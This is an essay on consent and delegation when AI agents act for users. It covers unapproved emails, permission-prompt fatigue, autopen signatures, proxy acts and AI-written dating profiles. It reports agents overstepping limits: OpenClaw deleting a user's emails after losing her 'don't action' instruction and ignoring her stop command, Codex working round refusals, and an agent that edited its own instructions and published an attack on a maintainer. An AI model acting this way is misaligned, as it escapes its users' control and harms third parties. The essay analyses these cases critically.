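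If autonomy is a matter of how well her life fits her values, the investor may have no complaint. An innocuous email is unlikely to conflict with anything she cares about, and she might be glad to have one fewer to write when she is busy. Cases of harmless bypassing can therefore help show which idea of autonomy someone holds. A person who sees nothing wrong with the thank-you card probably thinks having the final say matters mainly as a way of living by one's own values.

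The neighbour personally wronged Stanton, but software has no duties, so a complaint about the email has to be against Spear Street. How serious the complaint is depends on why the assistant sent the message. If the company decided that Instinct could send routine emails unasked and did not make this clear, it took a decision away from every user who connected an account. If its engineers had built an approval step and a bug skipped it, the email was closer to an accident, for which the company owes a fix and an explanation.

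### What the secretary may send

Secretaries send letters every day that their employers never see in draft. This does not wrong the employers, because the secretaries have standing permission, so sending a message without a preview is not wrong in itself. Spear Street could claim standing permission too, since Stanton had connected her email to a product whose purpose is to get things done for her. The disagreement would then be about what each permission covers.

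In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), the philosopher Tom Dougherty argues that consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about what someone else may do, rather than a private state of mind. He argues that its scope depends on the evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. This resembles the legal test of an agent's actual authority, although Dougherty is concerned with which acts are permissible rather than with who is bound by them.

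The secretary has plenty of evidence that her employer wants her to send replies unreviewed. Her employer has told her which letters to handle, has read many of her replies and corrected a few, and has kept giving her the same work. She can also recognise an unusual letter and ask about it. Stanton's only reported act of consent was connecting her account. An assistant needs access to an inbox even to summarise it, so connecting an account is weak evidence that the user wants the assistant to send messages she has not read. If a setup screen had said plainly that Instinct sends routine replies by itself, and Stanton had chosen that option, her consent would have covered the innocuous email, and her annoyance would have been a reason to change the setting.

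Other philosophers hold that the scope of consent depends on what the consenting person has in mind. This view protects people from permissions they never meant to give. But it also implies that a secretary can wrong her employer by acting against a reservation he never mentioned, which she would have no way to avoid. Dougherty's account is fairer to the secretary but protects careless users less, because someone who ticks a clearly worded box without reading it may have permitted something she never wanted.

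Dougherty's account also helps with the students' email. They had told the agent to send it, so sending was within scope. They had never seen the agent write to a professor, though, and had given it no sign that any reasonable wording would do. An employer who has corrected fifty of a secretary's letters has given that sign. A preview therefore matters most at the start, and an agent can reasonably need fewer of them once its user has seen and accepted enough of its work. (Whether it may also imitate the user's style is a separate matter.)

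Software can misjudge this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check in its programming tool that assesses what a user has authorised. The check treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it should treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. When Anthropic ran it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, it let 17% through. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but had accepted as consent something that did not cover the action, such as a vague request to clean up some code or the user's earlier approval of a similar step. A new secretary makes the same mistake if she declines all her employer's invitations because he once let her decline one.

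### When people stop reading the prompts

The students wanted to preview one email. Someone whose assistant writes forty a day would have to approve them all, and studies of programmers suggest that few people would keep reading the previews.

Anthropic's programming customers approve nearly every permission prompt. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

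Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own files might read more carefully. The lack of consequences is a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because mistakes had no consequences at the start either. Some testers may have grown tired of the work.

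People have a sensible reason to stop reading approval prompts. Most requests are harmless, so someone who has approved fifty of them has learned that reading the prompt rarely changes their answer. When a dangerous request comes, it appears in the same kind of box with the same button.

An approval is informative only if the person would have refused a different request. Suppose that people approve 97% of harmless requests, which is Anthropic's figure for all prompts, and 95% of dangerous ones, as its testers did late in a session. An approval is then only about 1.02 times as likely for a harmless request as for a dangerous one, so it is almost no evidence that the request is harmless. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different groups of people, but they would have to be very different for an approval to be strong evidence.

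For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher because people were describing their own behaviour. One interviewee complained that agents lose their advantage "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

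Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as proof that the user wants the same decision in future. This limits how far conduct can imply consent. If Hanna had approved forty acceptances in a row, an assistant that learned from her clicks might stop asking, though she may have approved them because she was in a hurry rather than because she liked them.

Some people deliberately stop reading prompts. Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees paid less attention when the agent was working in a closed environment where it could do little damage. Anthropic found something similar in a February 2026 study of how people use its programming tool. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, an anonymous set of notes on the study, the share is above 40% for people who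 have used the tool at least 750 times, and experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. Instead of approving each step, these users give a standing permission and intervene occasionally, which is roughly how an employer supervises a secretary.

Whether a reflexive click counts as consent depends partly on who is relying on it. If Stanton approves an email without reading it, the recipient can fairly treat it as hers, because he has no reason to doubt that she meant to send it. The assistant's maker may know much more. If it has measured how seldom its users read prompts, it has good evidence that a particular click does not express a decision about a particular message. On Dougherty's account, that evidence affects how the company should interpret the click. Pointing out that the user had pressed "approve" would be a weak answer to a complaint.

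Adults who agree to things without reading them are partly to blame for what follows, as are people who sign leases unread. But a product's maker is also partly responsible if it asks for more attention than people have and they stop giving it. A landlord presents one lease, whereas Anthropic says developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to its prompts.

Pochampally and colleagues propose letting users set different rules for different actions, such as having the agent always ask before sending emails but never before searching files. This would reserve people's attention for the messages that others will read, but it would not fix everything. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules the participants wrote in advance stopped less overreach than either approving each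 action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. Most of these rules told the agent to ask, and when the agent overstepped, a participant had usually approved the action when asked.

### The instruction that Yue's agent lost

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta, let the AI agent OpenClaw work on her main email inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her main inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary to keep the conversation within the amount of text a model can process. The summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. She used her phone to tell it to stop,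 but this had no effect, and she had to run to her computer.

Yue had not permitted any deletions. Her instruction still applied after the agent lost its copy, because her permission depended on what she had told the agent, not on how much of it the software kept. An agent gains no authority by discarding a record of a person's wishes, just as a secretary gains none by losing a memo that told her to wait.

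Yue had asked clearly for a check and had first tried the agent on something unimportant, so inattention does not explain this failure. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a post in which she said she had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. Weeks of good work are usually a sound reason to trust a secretary with more, but they were a poor guide here because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Fortune (2026) reports that at a technology congress in Barcelona the next week, the researcher Kate Crawford said that if someone in Yue's position was having problems, everyone should be asking how to make such systems robust.

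An important limit should not depend on the agent's memory of a conversation. If a separate setting had blocked deletions until Yue pressed a button, compaction could not have removed it. She also needed a way to stop the agent remotely, because a person who can't stop an agent has lost control of the permission she gave it.

An agent can also keep a refusal in its records but interpret it too narrowly. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the refusals. "No" might have ruled out one command or the whole approach, so an agent has to interpret refusals as much as permissions.

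### An operator who waived every check

The person who ran an AI agent called MJ Rathbun did not want it to ask before acting. In February 2026, the agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

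*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's statement, which nobody has verified. According to the statement, the operator had set the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. After the agent passed on complaints about the post, the operator told it to act more professionally but left it running. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as the agent.

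If the operator ordered the attack, the operator is responsible for it. If the agent acted alone, the blanket permission affects only what the operator can hold against the agent. Someone who says "don't ask me" can no longer complain, as Stanton could, that a message went out without their decision. But the operator could not give up any complaint on Shambaugh's behalf. Shambaugh had agreed to nothing, and it made no difference to him whether the agent had asked its operator before attacking him.

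The operator was careless even if, as they could argue, the permission never covered a personal attack. The file that set the agent's personality told it not to be "an asshole", and the post arguably broke that rule. But the file also told the agent not to back down when it was right, and said that everything was "fair game" except being an asshole and leaking private information. The operator was unsure when some of these lines had appeared, and the agent could edit the file itself. So the operator had given a publishing tool to an agent whose instructions they no longer fully knew, and had told it not to consult them. This is less bad than writing the attack, but the permission made the carelessness worse by removing the step at which the operator might have read the post.

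A manager who tells an employee to stop asking and use her judgment is not to blame for every rude email the employee sends. The manager has usually seen her judgment at work, and the person she insults can complain to her or her employer. The agent's operator described the project as a social experiment, which suggests they did not know how the agent would behave. The agent acted under an invented name, so Shambaugh had no person to complain to. He reports that the operator kept it running for six days after the post appeared. By then the agent had passed on complaints about what it had written, and the operator could have read the post, taken it down or switched the agent off.

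## The presidential autopen and what a signature requires

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature with a real pen. A president's staff can use one to put his name on a document he has never touched. The machine adds only the signature, whereas Stanton's assistant also wrote the message and chose to send it.

The US Constitution says that if a president approves a bill "he shall sign it". In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature...* (July 2005), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the White House on law, concluded that he need not sign by hand and may tell a subordinate to affix his signature, for example by autopen. The office stressed that it was not suggesting he could delegate the decision to approve and sign the bill. Its opinion is legal advice, and courts need not follow it.

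The lawyers relied on an old rule about signatures. In 1701 an English chief justice held that a man could authorise someone else to write his name on a bill of exchange, with the same effect as if he had written it himself. In 1824 the US Attorney General, William Wirt, advised that a Treasury secretary too ill to write could use a stamp. Wirt assumed that the secretary could still see what was happening, so that nobody could pass off one paper as another. The lawyers added that the Constitution requires the president to "return" a bill he rejects, and nobody expects him to carry it back to Congress himself.

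Practice was against the office. Every president until then had signed bills by hand, and on its own earlier advice staff had at least twice flown a bill halfway around the world for a signature. The office explained this by technology, since for most of American history a president could not study a bill's exact text before the paper reached him. Barack Obama later planned to use the method for a bill while he was abroad, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does "Sign" Mean?*

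The Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of Joe Biden, thinks the opinion is wrong. Racket News' *Timeline* quotes its argument that a handwritten signature is an important safeguard against fraud. Wirt had already accepted that a stamp might be easier to forge than handwriting, and thought this could be a good reason for lawmakers to ban stamps. Until they did, he saw nothing in the word "sign" that required a person's own hand.

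### The dispute over Biden's pardons

Biden signed a pardon for his son Hunter by hand in December 2024. Staff used the autopen for pardons dated 19 January 2025, the day before he left office, including pardons for five other relatives, according to The New York Sun's *Oversight Committee Calls on DOJ To Investigate Legitimacy of Biden Pardons*. In June 2025 his successor, Donald Trump, ordered an investigation into whether aides had used the machine to conceal Biden's mental decline.

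The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published its own findings that October, after interviewing 14 former aides. It claimed that aides hid Biden's decline and exercised presidential authority without his direct authorisation (House Oversight Committee, *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency*, 2025). The committee's chairman, James Comer, called the resulting autopen-signed actions "null and void". Brown and Cappelletti found no concrete evidence in the report that Biden was unaware of any law, pardon or order signed in his name (*House Republicans unveil Biden autopen report, but offer little new information*, 2025). The committee did not subpoena Biden (CBS 58, *GOP-led Oversight Committee says Biden pardons signed by autopen are 'void'*).

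Biden replied, "I made the decisions about the pardons, executive orders, legislation and proclamations," and called any suggestion otherwise "ridiculous and false". House Oversight Democrats (2025) argue that the aides' testimony supports him. They cite his last chief of staff, Jeffrey Zients, who said pardon decisions followed "many, many meetings". They add that no witness could confirm that anyone had used the autopen for clemency or an executive order without Biden's knowledge.

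In November 2025 Trump announced that he had terminated the executive actions Biden signed by autopen, and Comer welcomed the move in the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump's Termination of Biden Executive Actions* (2025). The autopen hardly matters for executive orders, because a president can withdraw a predecessor's orders however they were signed. But *GOP Rep Demands Biden's Pardons to Be 'Declared Null and Void'* (2026), published by The New Civil Rights Movement, a news site hostile to Comer, points out that no mechanism allows a later president to revoke a completed pardon. Trump's declaration could therefore affect the pardons only if Biden had never granted them.

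The administration does not seem to have acted consistently on that view. The Daily Signal's *Oversight Project Demands DOJ to Act on Trump Reversal* quotes the Oversight Project's president complaining that the Justice Department was still releasing prisoners whose sentences Biden had shortened by autopen. In July 2026 Trump said of the pardon for Anthony Fauci, the former infectious disease official, "he was pardoned by Biden, and I respect that". According to Townhall's *Trump Just Said What He Will Do About Biden's Autopen Pardon* (2026), he still doubted that Biden had known about many of the pardons but accepted that this would be impossible to prove.

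Reports on the criminal investigation conflict. A source told CBS News in March 2026 that prosecutors had dropped it because they could not find a "legal hook" (CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*). Rabinowitz and Reid (2026), in *Justice Department autopen investigation isn't over yet, official says*, quote a senior official who said that prosecutors were still examining whether aides had gone beyond what Biden authorised. The official did not think that "smart people in the room" doubted a president's power to use an autopen for pardons. In February 2026, a federal judge ruled in a case about where the government could imprison 20 men whose death sentences Biden had commuted. The judge blocked their transfer to a Supermax prison because it probably violated their right to due process (Associated Press' *Trump administration can't move former death row inmates to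 Supermax prison*, 2026).

### Evidence of a decision

Most people on both sides therefore accept that the machine may sign, but they disagree about whether Biden made the decisions. Long before his presidency, government lawyers had considered how to prove that a president had made a decision. When Woodrow Wilson fell ill, his Secretary of State asked whether he could sign diplomats' commissions in Wilson's name. Historians have since questioned who was making decisions in Wilson's White House, but the Office of Legal Counsel notes that Wilson had apparently appointed these diplomats, and the Senate had confirmed them, before his illness.

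In 1926 Alfred Wheat, a Justice Department lawyer, approved printed presidential signatures on postmasters' commissions, provided that the Postmaster General received the president's direction naming the person and the office before each commission went out. Wheat wrote that, whatever the mechanics, the record should show that the appointee was the president's choice. To create such a record, a lawyer considering marshals' commissions in 1954 recommended that the president sign one memorandum listing the names. Staff would then add his printed signature to each commission.

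A memorandum like that, naming the five relatives, would have answered much of the committee's case about 19 January. According to The New York Sun, the committee says those pardons apparently came out of an in-person meeting that nobody documented at the time, and that Zients, not Biden, gave the verbal approval. Without a record, outsiders cannot easily tell whether an aide who says yes is passing on the president's decision or making it in the president's place.

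The committee treats the missing records as a reason to consider the actions void. But it also complains that Biden's White House kept poor records, which weakens that inference, because a careless office would leave gaps whether or not Biden had made the decisions. In June 2026 Comer said that nobody involved in authorising the autopen had ever met Biden to discuss an individual pardon. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's account of the meeting, unless the people there did not discuss individual recipients.

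The aides' testimony is better evidence than a gap in the files, but the aides would be admitting serious misconduct if they said anything else. Biden is best placed to know what he decided, but he too has an interest in the answer, and his critics doubt his memory. If he never decided to grant the pardons, he can't make up for that by endorsing them now, because he lost the power to pardon when he left office.

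A handwritten signature would have proved less than the Oversight Project suggests. It shows that a person held the pen, but people sign papers without reading them, much as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. A record made before the signing would be better evidence if it showed what the president had been told and what he chose, and if it came from him and not only from the people carrying out his choice.

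People also disagree about how specific the choice must be. Fox News' *DOJ continues Biden autopen probe* reports that the issue under review is whether Biden personally approved each name on the clemency lists. Comer has criticised a grant of clemency to about 1,500 people, arguing that a president "has to know who he's pardoning". Democrats answer that Trump pardoned more than 1,500 people over the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and that he said examining the cases individually would be "very, very cumbersome".

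A president who chooses a rule, such as mercy for everyone convicted of a particular offence, has made a decision even if he never reads the names. But if the rule is vague, whoever applies it decides who goes free. In *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*, Schemmel (2026) reports on internal emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct some of Biden's grants. Their difficulty suggests that parts of the decision were left for others to complete, though it doesn't show that Biden was absent.

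Voiding every pardon that lacks a record of the president's approval would return people to prison because staff kept poor records. Upholding them all would give staff little reason to keep records, although the government could discipline staff without punishing the people pardoned. The balance is different for an AI agent, because software can record each approval with almost no effort. If a company's product normally logs approvals but has no record of one for a particular email, that is good evidence that the user never approved it.

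### The hand, the words and the decision

When a president signs a bill by autopen, a machine writes the signature and Congress has written the text. The president contributes only the decision, and that is enough to make the signing his act. The Virginia Tech students were in a similar position. They had decided to email the professor, and OpenClaw wrote and sent the message. At Davos, the agent decided to sponsor, wrote the words and carried out the decision.

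The 2005 opinion doesn't justify what happened at Davos, because the office approved only the use of another hand. That doesn't mean an agent may never supply all three. In the same opinion, the office quotes Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century Supreme Court justice, for the general rule that whatever a competent adult may do himself "he may do by another". Hanna can let an assistant decide which dinners she attends, because that decision is hers to delegate. A president, however, holds the power to approve bills on behalf of the public, who chose him to exercise it, so he may not delegate it for his own convenience.

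Words and decisions are also harder to separate in correspondence than in legislation. A president approves a fixed text, but a user who tells an assistant to "say no to Tom" has decided only to decline. The assistant must still choose a reason and a tone. If it writes, "I can't on Saturday, but let me host you in March," it has declined as instructed and also invited Tom to the user's home.

### Acts that have to be one's own

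In 1855 Attorney General Caleb Cushing called a president's approval of a bill a personal act, "like the vote of a Senator". Another person can still do some part of most acts that seem too personal to delegate. The table gives the usual position, although local law varies.

| Act | What another can supply | Main source of the limit | Effect of later adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | Wording and signature | Fraud prevention | Works during life, with the required formalities |
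| Oath | Wording | The person's own state of mind | She must take the oath herself |
| Sworn statement | Wording, sometimes the signature | The person's own state of mind | She must swear to it now |
| Vote | The mark on the ballot, sometimes the choice | Fraud prevention | Usually too late |
| Marriage | Presence and spoken consent, where proxies are legal | Custom, with some fraud prevention | Usually needs a new ceremony |
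| Resignation | All of it, if authorised | Custom and formal rules | Usually works |
| Promise | All of it, if authorised | Custom, for solemn or intimate promises | Works from then on |
| Apology | Wording and delivery | The person's own state of mind | Works in part |

England's Statute of Frauds of 1677 allowed a person to have someone else sign their will, provided that the signer did so in their presence, at their express direction, and before witnesses. In an 1814 Kentucky case, David Cochran had written out another man's will and signed that man's name to it while the two were alone. The court upheld the will because witnesses had later heard the man acknowledge it as his. These precautions mainly guard against fraud, since a will takes effect after the one person who could disown it has died.

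Voting rules also sometimes let one person act for another. A helper can mark a blind voter's ballot, and Britain lets some absent voters appoint a proxy. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US House of Representatives let absent members vote through colleagues, who had to follow their exact instructions. A British proxy can ignore the voter's wishes in the privacy of the booth, so the law there accepts some risk that the proxy will make the choice. Limits on voting for others are mostly meant to prevent fraud, pressure and vote buying.

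In the few places that allow marriage by proxy, such as Montana for some members of the armed forces, a stand-in gives consent at the ceremony for an absent person who has normally chosen whom to marry. If an AI agent also chose the spouse, it would be arranging a marriage the absent person had not consented to. Other places require both people to attend, partly to detect forced and sham marriages, but much of the reason is custom, since an official could question an absent partner by video.

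Resigning from a job is more like cancelling a lease, because an authorised lawyer can do it. Employers ask for a signed letter mainly as proof of the resignation. Some offices have stricter formal requirements. By statute, the only evidence of a US president's resignation is a written instrument that he has subscribed. An agent can also make a promise for someone, as when a builder's manager promises that the builder will finish by June. Wedding vows and deathbed promises are different mainly because people customarily expect to hear them from the person who will have to keep them.

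Oaths and sworn statements depend on the person's state of mind. Court officials supply the words of an oath, but the witness has to commit herself to telling the truth. In 1917 the Justice Department let an engraver put an official's signature on certificates attached to farm loan bonds, but the official still had to satisfy himself that each certificate was true before the bonds were issued. If an AI agent completes Hanna's insurance claim and ticks "I swear that these facts are correct", nobody has sworn to the facts, even if they are all accurate. Hanna has not vouched for them, and the software cannot put its own conscience or liberty at stake.

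An apology seems to fail for the same reason. Suppose Hanna forgets the dinner and, before she realises, her assistant writes to Tom, "I'm so sorry I let you down." Apologies may not require remorse, since a sulking child who mutters "sorry" has apologised, if badly, and a prime minister can apologise in a speechwriter's words for a massacre that happened before she was born. But both know what they are apologising for and present themselves as acknowledging it. Hanna does neither. A standing instruction to say sorry for missed calls may cover a small courtesy, but she can't use one to acknowledge a wrong she doesn't know about.

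Defenders of such messages can reply that Hanna may adopt the apology later. Wirt wrote that "adoption and acknowledgment" of a signature written by someone else "makes it a man's own". Later adoption works well for a promise or a resignation, because those acts change what people owe each other from now on, and Hanna can take on the obligation whenever she learns of it. It works less well when an act tells others what a person knew or felt at the time. If the assistant files an insurance form on Friday and Hanna checks it on Monday, she can swear to it then, but she still hadn't checked it when it was filed.

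An apology has elements of both. Hanna can read the message, agree with every word and tell Tom so, and from then on he has an apology from her. He may reasonably care more about that second message, since it is the first sign that she knows what she did.

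## The dating profile an agent wrote in its user's voice

In February 2026 the news agency AFP reported that an AI agent had put its user on a dating site without his specific direction. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student and startup founder in California, had installed OpenClaw as an assistant and wanted to explore what it could do. According to the AFP report, carried by The Star as *Hot bots* (2026), he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent made him a profile on MoltMatch, where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening potential dates. The profile described him as someone who would build you a custom AI tool because you had mentioned a problem, then "take you on a midnight ride to watch the city lights".

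Luo told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". It had not yet brought him a match.

The evidence is thin because the story depends on Luo's own account of his instruction. The Straits Times' *When machines do the flirting* is the same AFP report, so it adds no independent confirmation. AFP quoted only one line of the profile, which doesn't show whether the agent wrote as Luo or about him. The difference matters because readers would assume Luo had written a first-person profile himself, whereas a third-person one would read more like a friend's recommendation.

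Luo's permission was loose enough that a dating site for agents, with a name that echoes Moltbook's, could count as one of the "other platforms". But an agent on MoltMatch describes its user to people who may want to meet him, while an agent on Moltbook chats with other agents. Telling an agent to join platforms is weak evidence that a user wants strangers to read a description of his character. Joining the site wasn't urgent, so the agent could have shown Luo a draft first.

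Luo, at least in the words AFP quotes, objected to how the profile portrayed him, whereas Stanton objected to an email whose only fault was that she had not decided to send it. Judged by Luo's values, the agent pursued something he wanted but misrepresented him. Even an accurate profile would have wronged him by the standard of sovereignty, because people choose what to tell strangers about themselves. An accurate profile might, for example, mention an illness that its subject would not have disclosed until the third date.

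### What a voice adds to a name

When staff sign a bill by autopen, readers take the signature only as evidence that the president approved the text. A personal message also gives its recipient evidence about the writer. The jokes and spelling suggest what sort of person wrote it. Warmth suggests that the writer likes the recipient and spent some time on the message, and an admission suggests trust.

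Suppose Hanna's assistant had written to Tom, "I'd love to come. I've been lonely since the divorce, so this means a lot." If Hanna isn't lonely, the assistant has told Tom something false about her. If she is, and the assistant learned it from her email, it has revealed something she may have told only her sister. Tom might well share something private in reply, without knowing that he was telling it to software.

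A dating profile consists almost entirely of this kind of evidence. People exaggerate in their profiles, and friends have always helped to write them, but even a vain profile shows a reader how its author wants to come across. Luo's profile showed only what a language model produced from the information it had about him.

Other dating tools leave more to the user. Scientific American describes a Hinge tool that encourages people to give better answers without writing the answers for them, and apps such as Rizz that suggest replies to screenshots of incoming messages. Volar, which launched in late 2023 and closed in 2024, let users train AI versions of themselves that flirted with each other before the humans met. The magazine takes the closure as a sign that people want some involvement in their dating choices, although startups close for many reasons. Volar's users had at least chosen to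 send a copy, and someone who pastes in a suggested reply has read it first, but Luo had neither chosen to send an agent nor read the profile it wrote.

### Maya's deadlines

Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, imagine a designer and team lead called Maya who buys an AI version of herself, built from her emails, documents, meeting transcripts, calendar and voice samples. The twin drafts her replies, negotiates schedules, gives feedback on designs and eventually attends minor meetings in her place. Her managers like how responsive she has become. But the twin also accepts deadlines Maya would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly.

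Maya is invented, so her story shows how such a product could go wrong, not how often it does. Bonagiri and colleagues use it to distinguish four gaps. The *source gap* is that recipients may not know whether a message came from Maya, from the twin, or from a person using the twin's help. A client who reads "Friday is fine" may think an experienced designer has checked her workload, when nobody has, and stop worrying about the deadline.

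An *authorisation gap* occurs when the twin stays within a broad permission but goes beyond what Maya would have endorsed in the circumstances. She let it settle scheduling conflicts, and a deadline is a scheduling matter. Luo's phrase "other platforms" was broad enough to allow the same gap.

The *interpretation gap* concerns what people conclude about Maya. Colleagues may take the twin's tone for hers and decide she has become easy to push around. The mistake can grow, because a twin that predicts she prefers conciliatory language will write conciliatory emails, which change her reputation and become data about her. Even her original emails could mislead the twin, since people write to their bosses under pressure and in a hurry.

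When the design isn't ready on Friday, there is also a *liability gap*. The maker can say that the twin learned from Maya's own data, her employer can say that she switched it on, and Maya can say that she never agreed to the date. Her position is weaker than Heyneman's was after Davos. His agent made one promise to a stranger, but Maya has let colleagues rely on the twin's answers for months without correcting them, so they have good reason to treat its promises as hers. She should either meet the deadline or renegotiate it herself.

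Bonagiri and colleagues propose labels on what a twin produces, records of who approved it, and separate permissions for modelling a person and for acting as her. A twin that drafts Maya's emails would need new authorisation before it could accept contracts. The client could not tell from a label alone whether Maya had agreed to Friday, so the records of approval matter as well. If she approved the message, its tone is hers too, because she left it unchanged.

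The word "twin" may mislead people. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue that researchers applied the metaphor to personalised language models without analysing it rigorously. A client who hears "Maya's twin" may expect Maya's judgment, but writing like her is a different ability from predicting her decisions.

### How well software can imitate one man

Luo could see that his profile was wrong because he knew himself. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's friends can spot an imitation. In their "Personal Imitation Game", a judge chats by text for up to ten minutes with two anonymous players. One is supposed to be someone the judge knows, and the other is imitating that person. All three discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal questions that would immediately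 identify the imitator.

The researchers first ran 30 rounds with human players only. Judges picked the right person in 17 rounds, hardly better than tossing a coin. Those who picked wrongly were 72% sure on average. In interviews, most groups said they relied on word choice, typing habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of diligence or sociability. People evidently treat a voice as evidence of identity, and it can mislead them even when nobody is using AI.

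The team then built an imitation of the paper's lead author. It drew on 434,085 messages he wrote between 2013 and 2024 on six services, including WhatsApp and Tinder. He added a 120-question personality test, notes on his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography that took him an hour to write. For each reply, the software found the 50 archived passages most similar to the current chat and sent them, with his profile, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers did not train their own model, and each request to Gemini cost about four cents.

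Twenty of his friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years, served as players and judges. Nobody told them beforehand that an AI was taking part.

| Who the judge was choosing between | Rounds | Whom judges picked |
|---|---|---|
| A person and someone imitating that person | 30 | The real person in 17 |
| The AI and a friend, both imitating the author | 10 | The AI in 7 |
| The author and the AI imitating him | 20 | The author in 13, the AI in 7 |

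Wellyanto and colleagues stress that none of these results differs reliably from chance. In the direct contest, the AI's true rate of fooling such judges could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%, and a perfect imitation would fool them about 50% of the time. The design was also uneven, because the author had to answer two chats at once and the judges had already seen the AI's writing in an earlier round. All the judges were men, and the software imitated only one person. Newer models than Gemini 1.5 Pro might do better.

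Friends who noticed something wrong often said the software exaggerated his manner. It repeated "Yo bruh" three times in the same format and used his "let's gooooo" too early in a conversation. One judge called it incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't push back. Maya's twin also failed to push back. Still, when the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, only six of the 20 said they had suspected it.

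These judges knew that one player was an impostor, but people reading their ordinary messages have no such warning. A stranger on a dating site also has no earlier messages to compare. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another study of imitation from private messages, in which current methods failed to convince acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Luo's potential matches would therefore have been among the easiest people to mislead.

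People write differently to different audiences, so an agent can reproduce someone's style accurately and still use it on the wrong occasion. An early version of the software wrote politely and with reserve when it used only the author's WhatsApp messages to his family, but was aggressively flirty when it used only his Tinder messages. Luo's agent may have tried to attract people with an offer of custom software because it based his profile on his work files, although AFP does not report what the agent had read.

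### The other people in the archive

The lead author sent only 38.9% of the messages in his archive, and roughly 265,000 came from other people. The archive covers 2,949 of his correspondents, and Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that these people had not explicitly consented. The study had ethics review. Only the lead author read the raw messages, and he removed sensitive conversations by hand. The team replaced names with codes before using the archive and destroyed it afterwards. During the games, a person watched every chat in case the AI revealed something about a third party, but it never did.

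These people arguably had to consent, because the system could repeat their messages to someone else, and ordinary users of such software will have no moderator watching. One could object that a man may reread his old letters without asking, and that his friends' phrases shape how he writes whether they like it or not, but rereading a letter doesn't put it into such a system. Some of the twenty friends had probably written messages in the archive, in which case their words helped build the imitation that fooled them.

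Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging platforms to handle consent, because a platform can notify the other person, honour a refusal for one conversation and withdraw access later. But ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages reads a local copy of the archive, where a platform could not enforce these controls. Wellyanto and colleagues consider notice the minimum and leave open whether people should have to opt in, since it is too late to ask everyone who wrote to the author in 2013. That difficulty is a reason to take less from the archive. The software could have learned the author's style from his own messages alone, although it would have lost context, and even his own messages contain facts about his friends.

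The user's own consent can fall short too. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a "consent gap" between agreeing that a system may use one's data and agreeing to whatever it later produces. Someone who lets an assistant read his files has not agreed to let it introduce him to strangers, just as a voice actor who records samples for audiobooks has not agreed to let that voice endorse a politician. They add that people can't easily withdraw consent once a model has trained on their data. The imitation game mostly avoided this problem because its messages were stored in a separate index that the researchers could delete.

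### Danaher and Nyholm's five conditions

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm propose that people may create and use a *digital duplicate*, a partial software copy of a particular person that acts at least partly on its own, if it meets five conditions. They claim only that meeting all five is enough. A duplicate that fails one may still be permissible, but someone has to justify it another way. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) applies this principle to the testimony of Holocaust survivors. Luo's agent is a borderline case, because he installed an assistant and not a copy of himself, but it did present his character to others.
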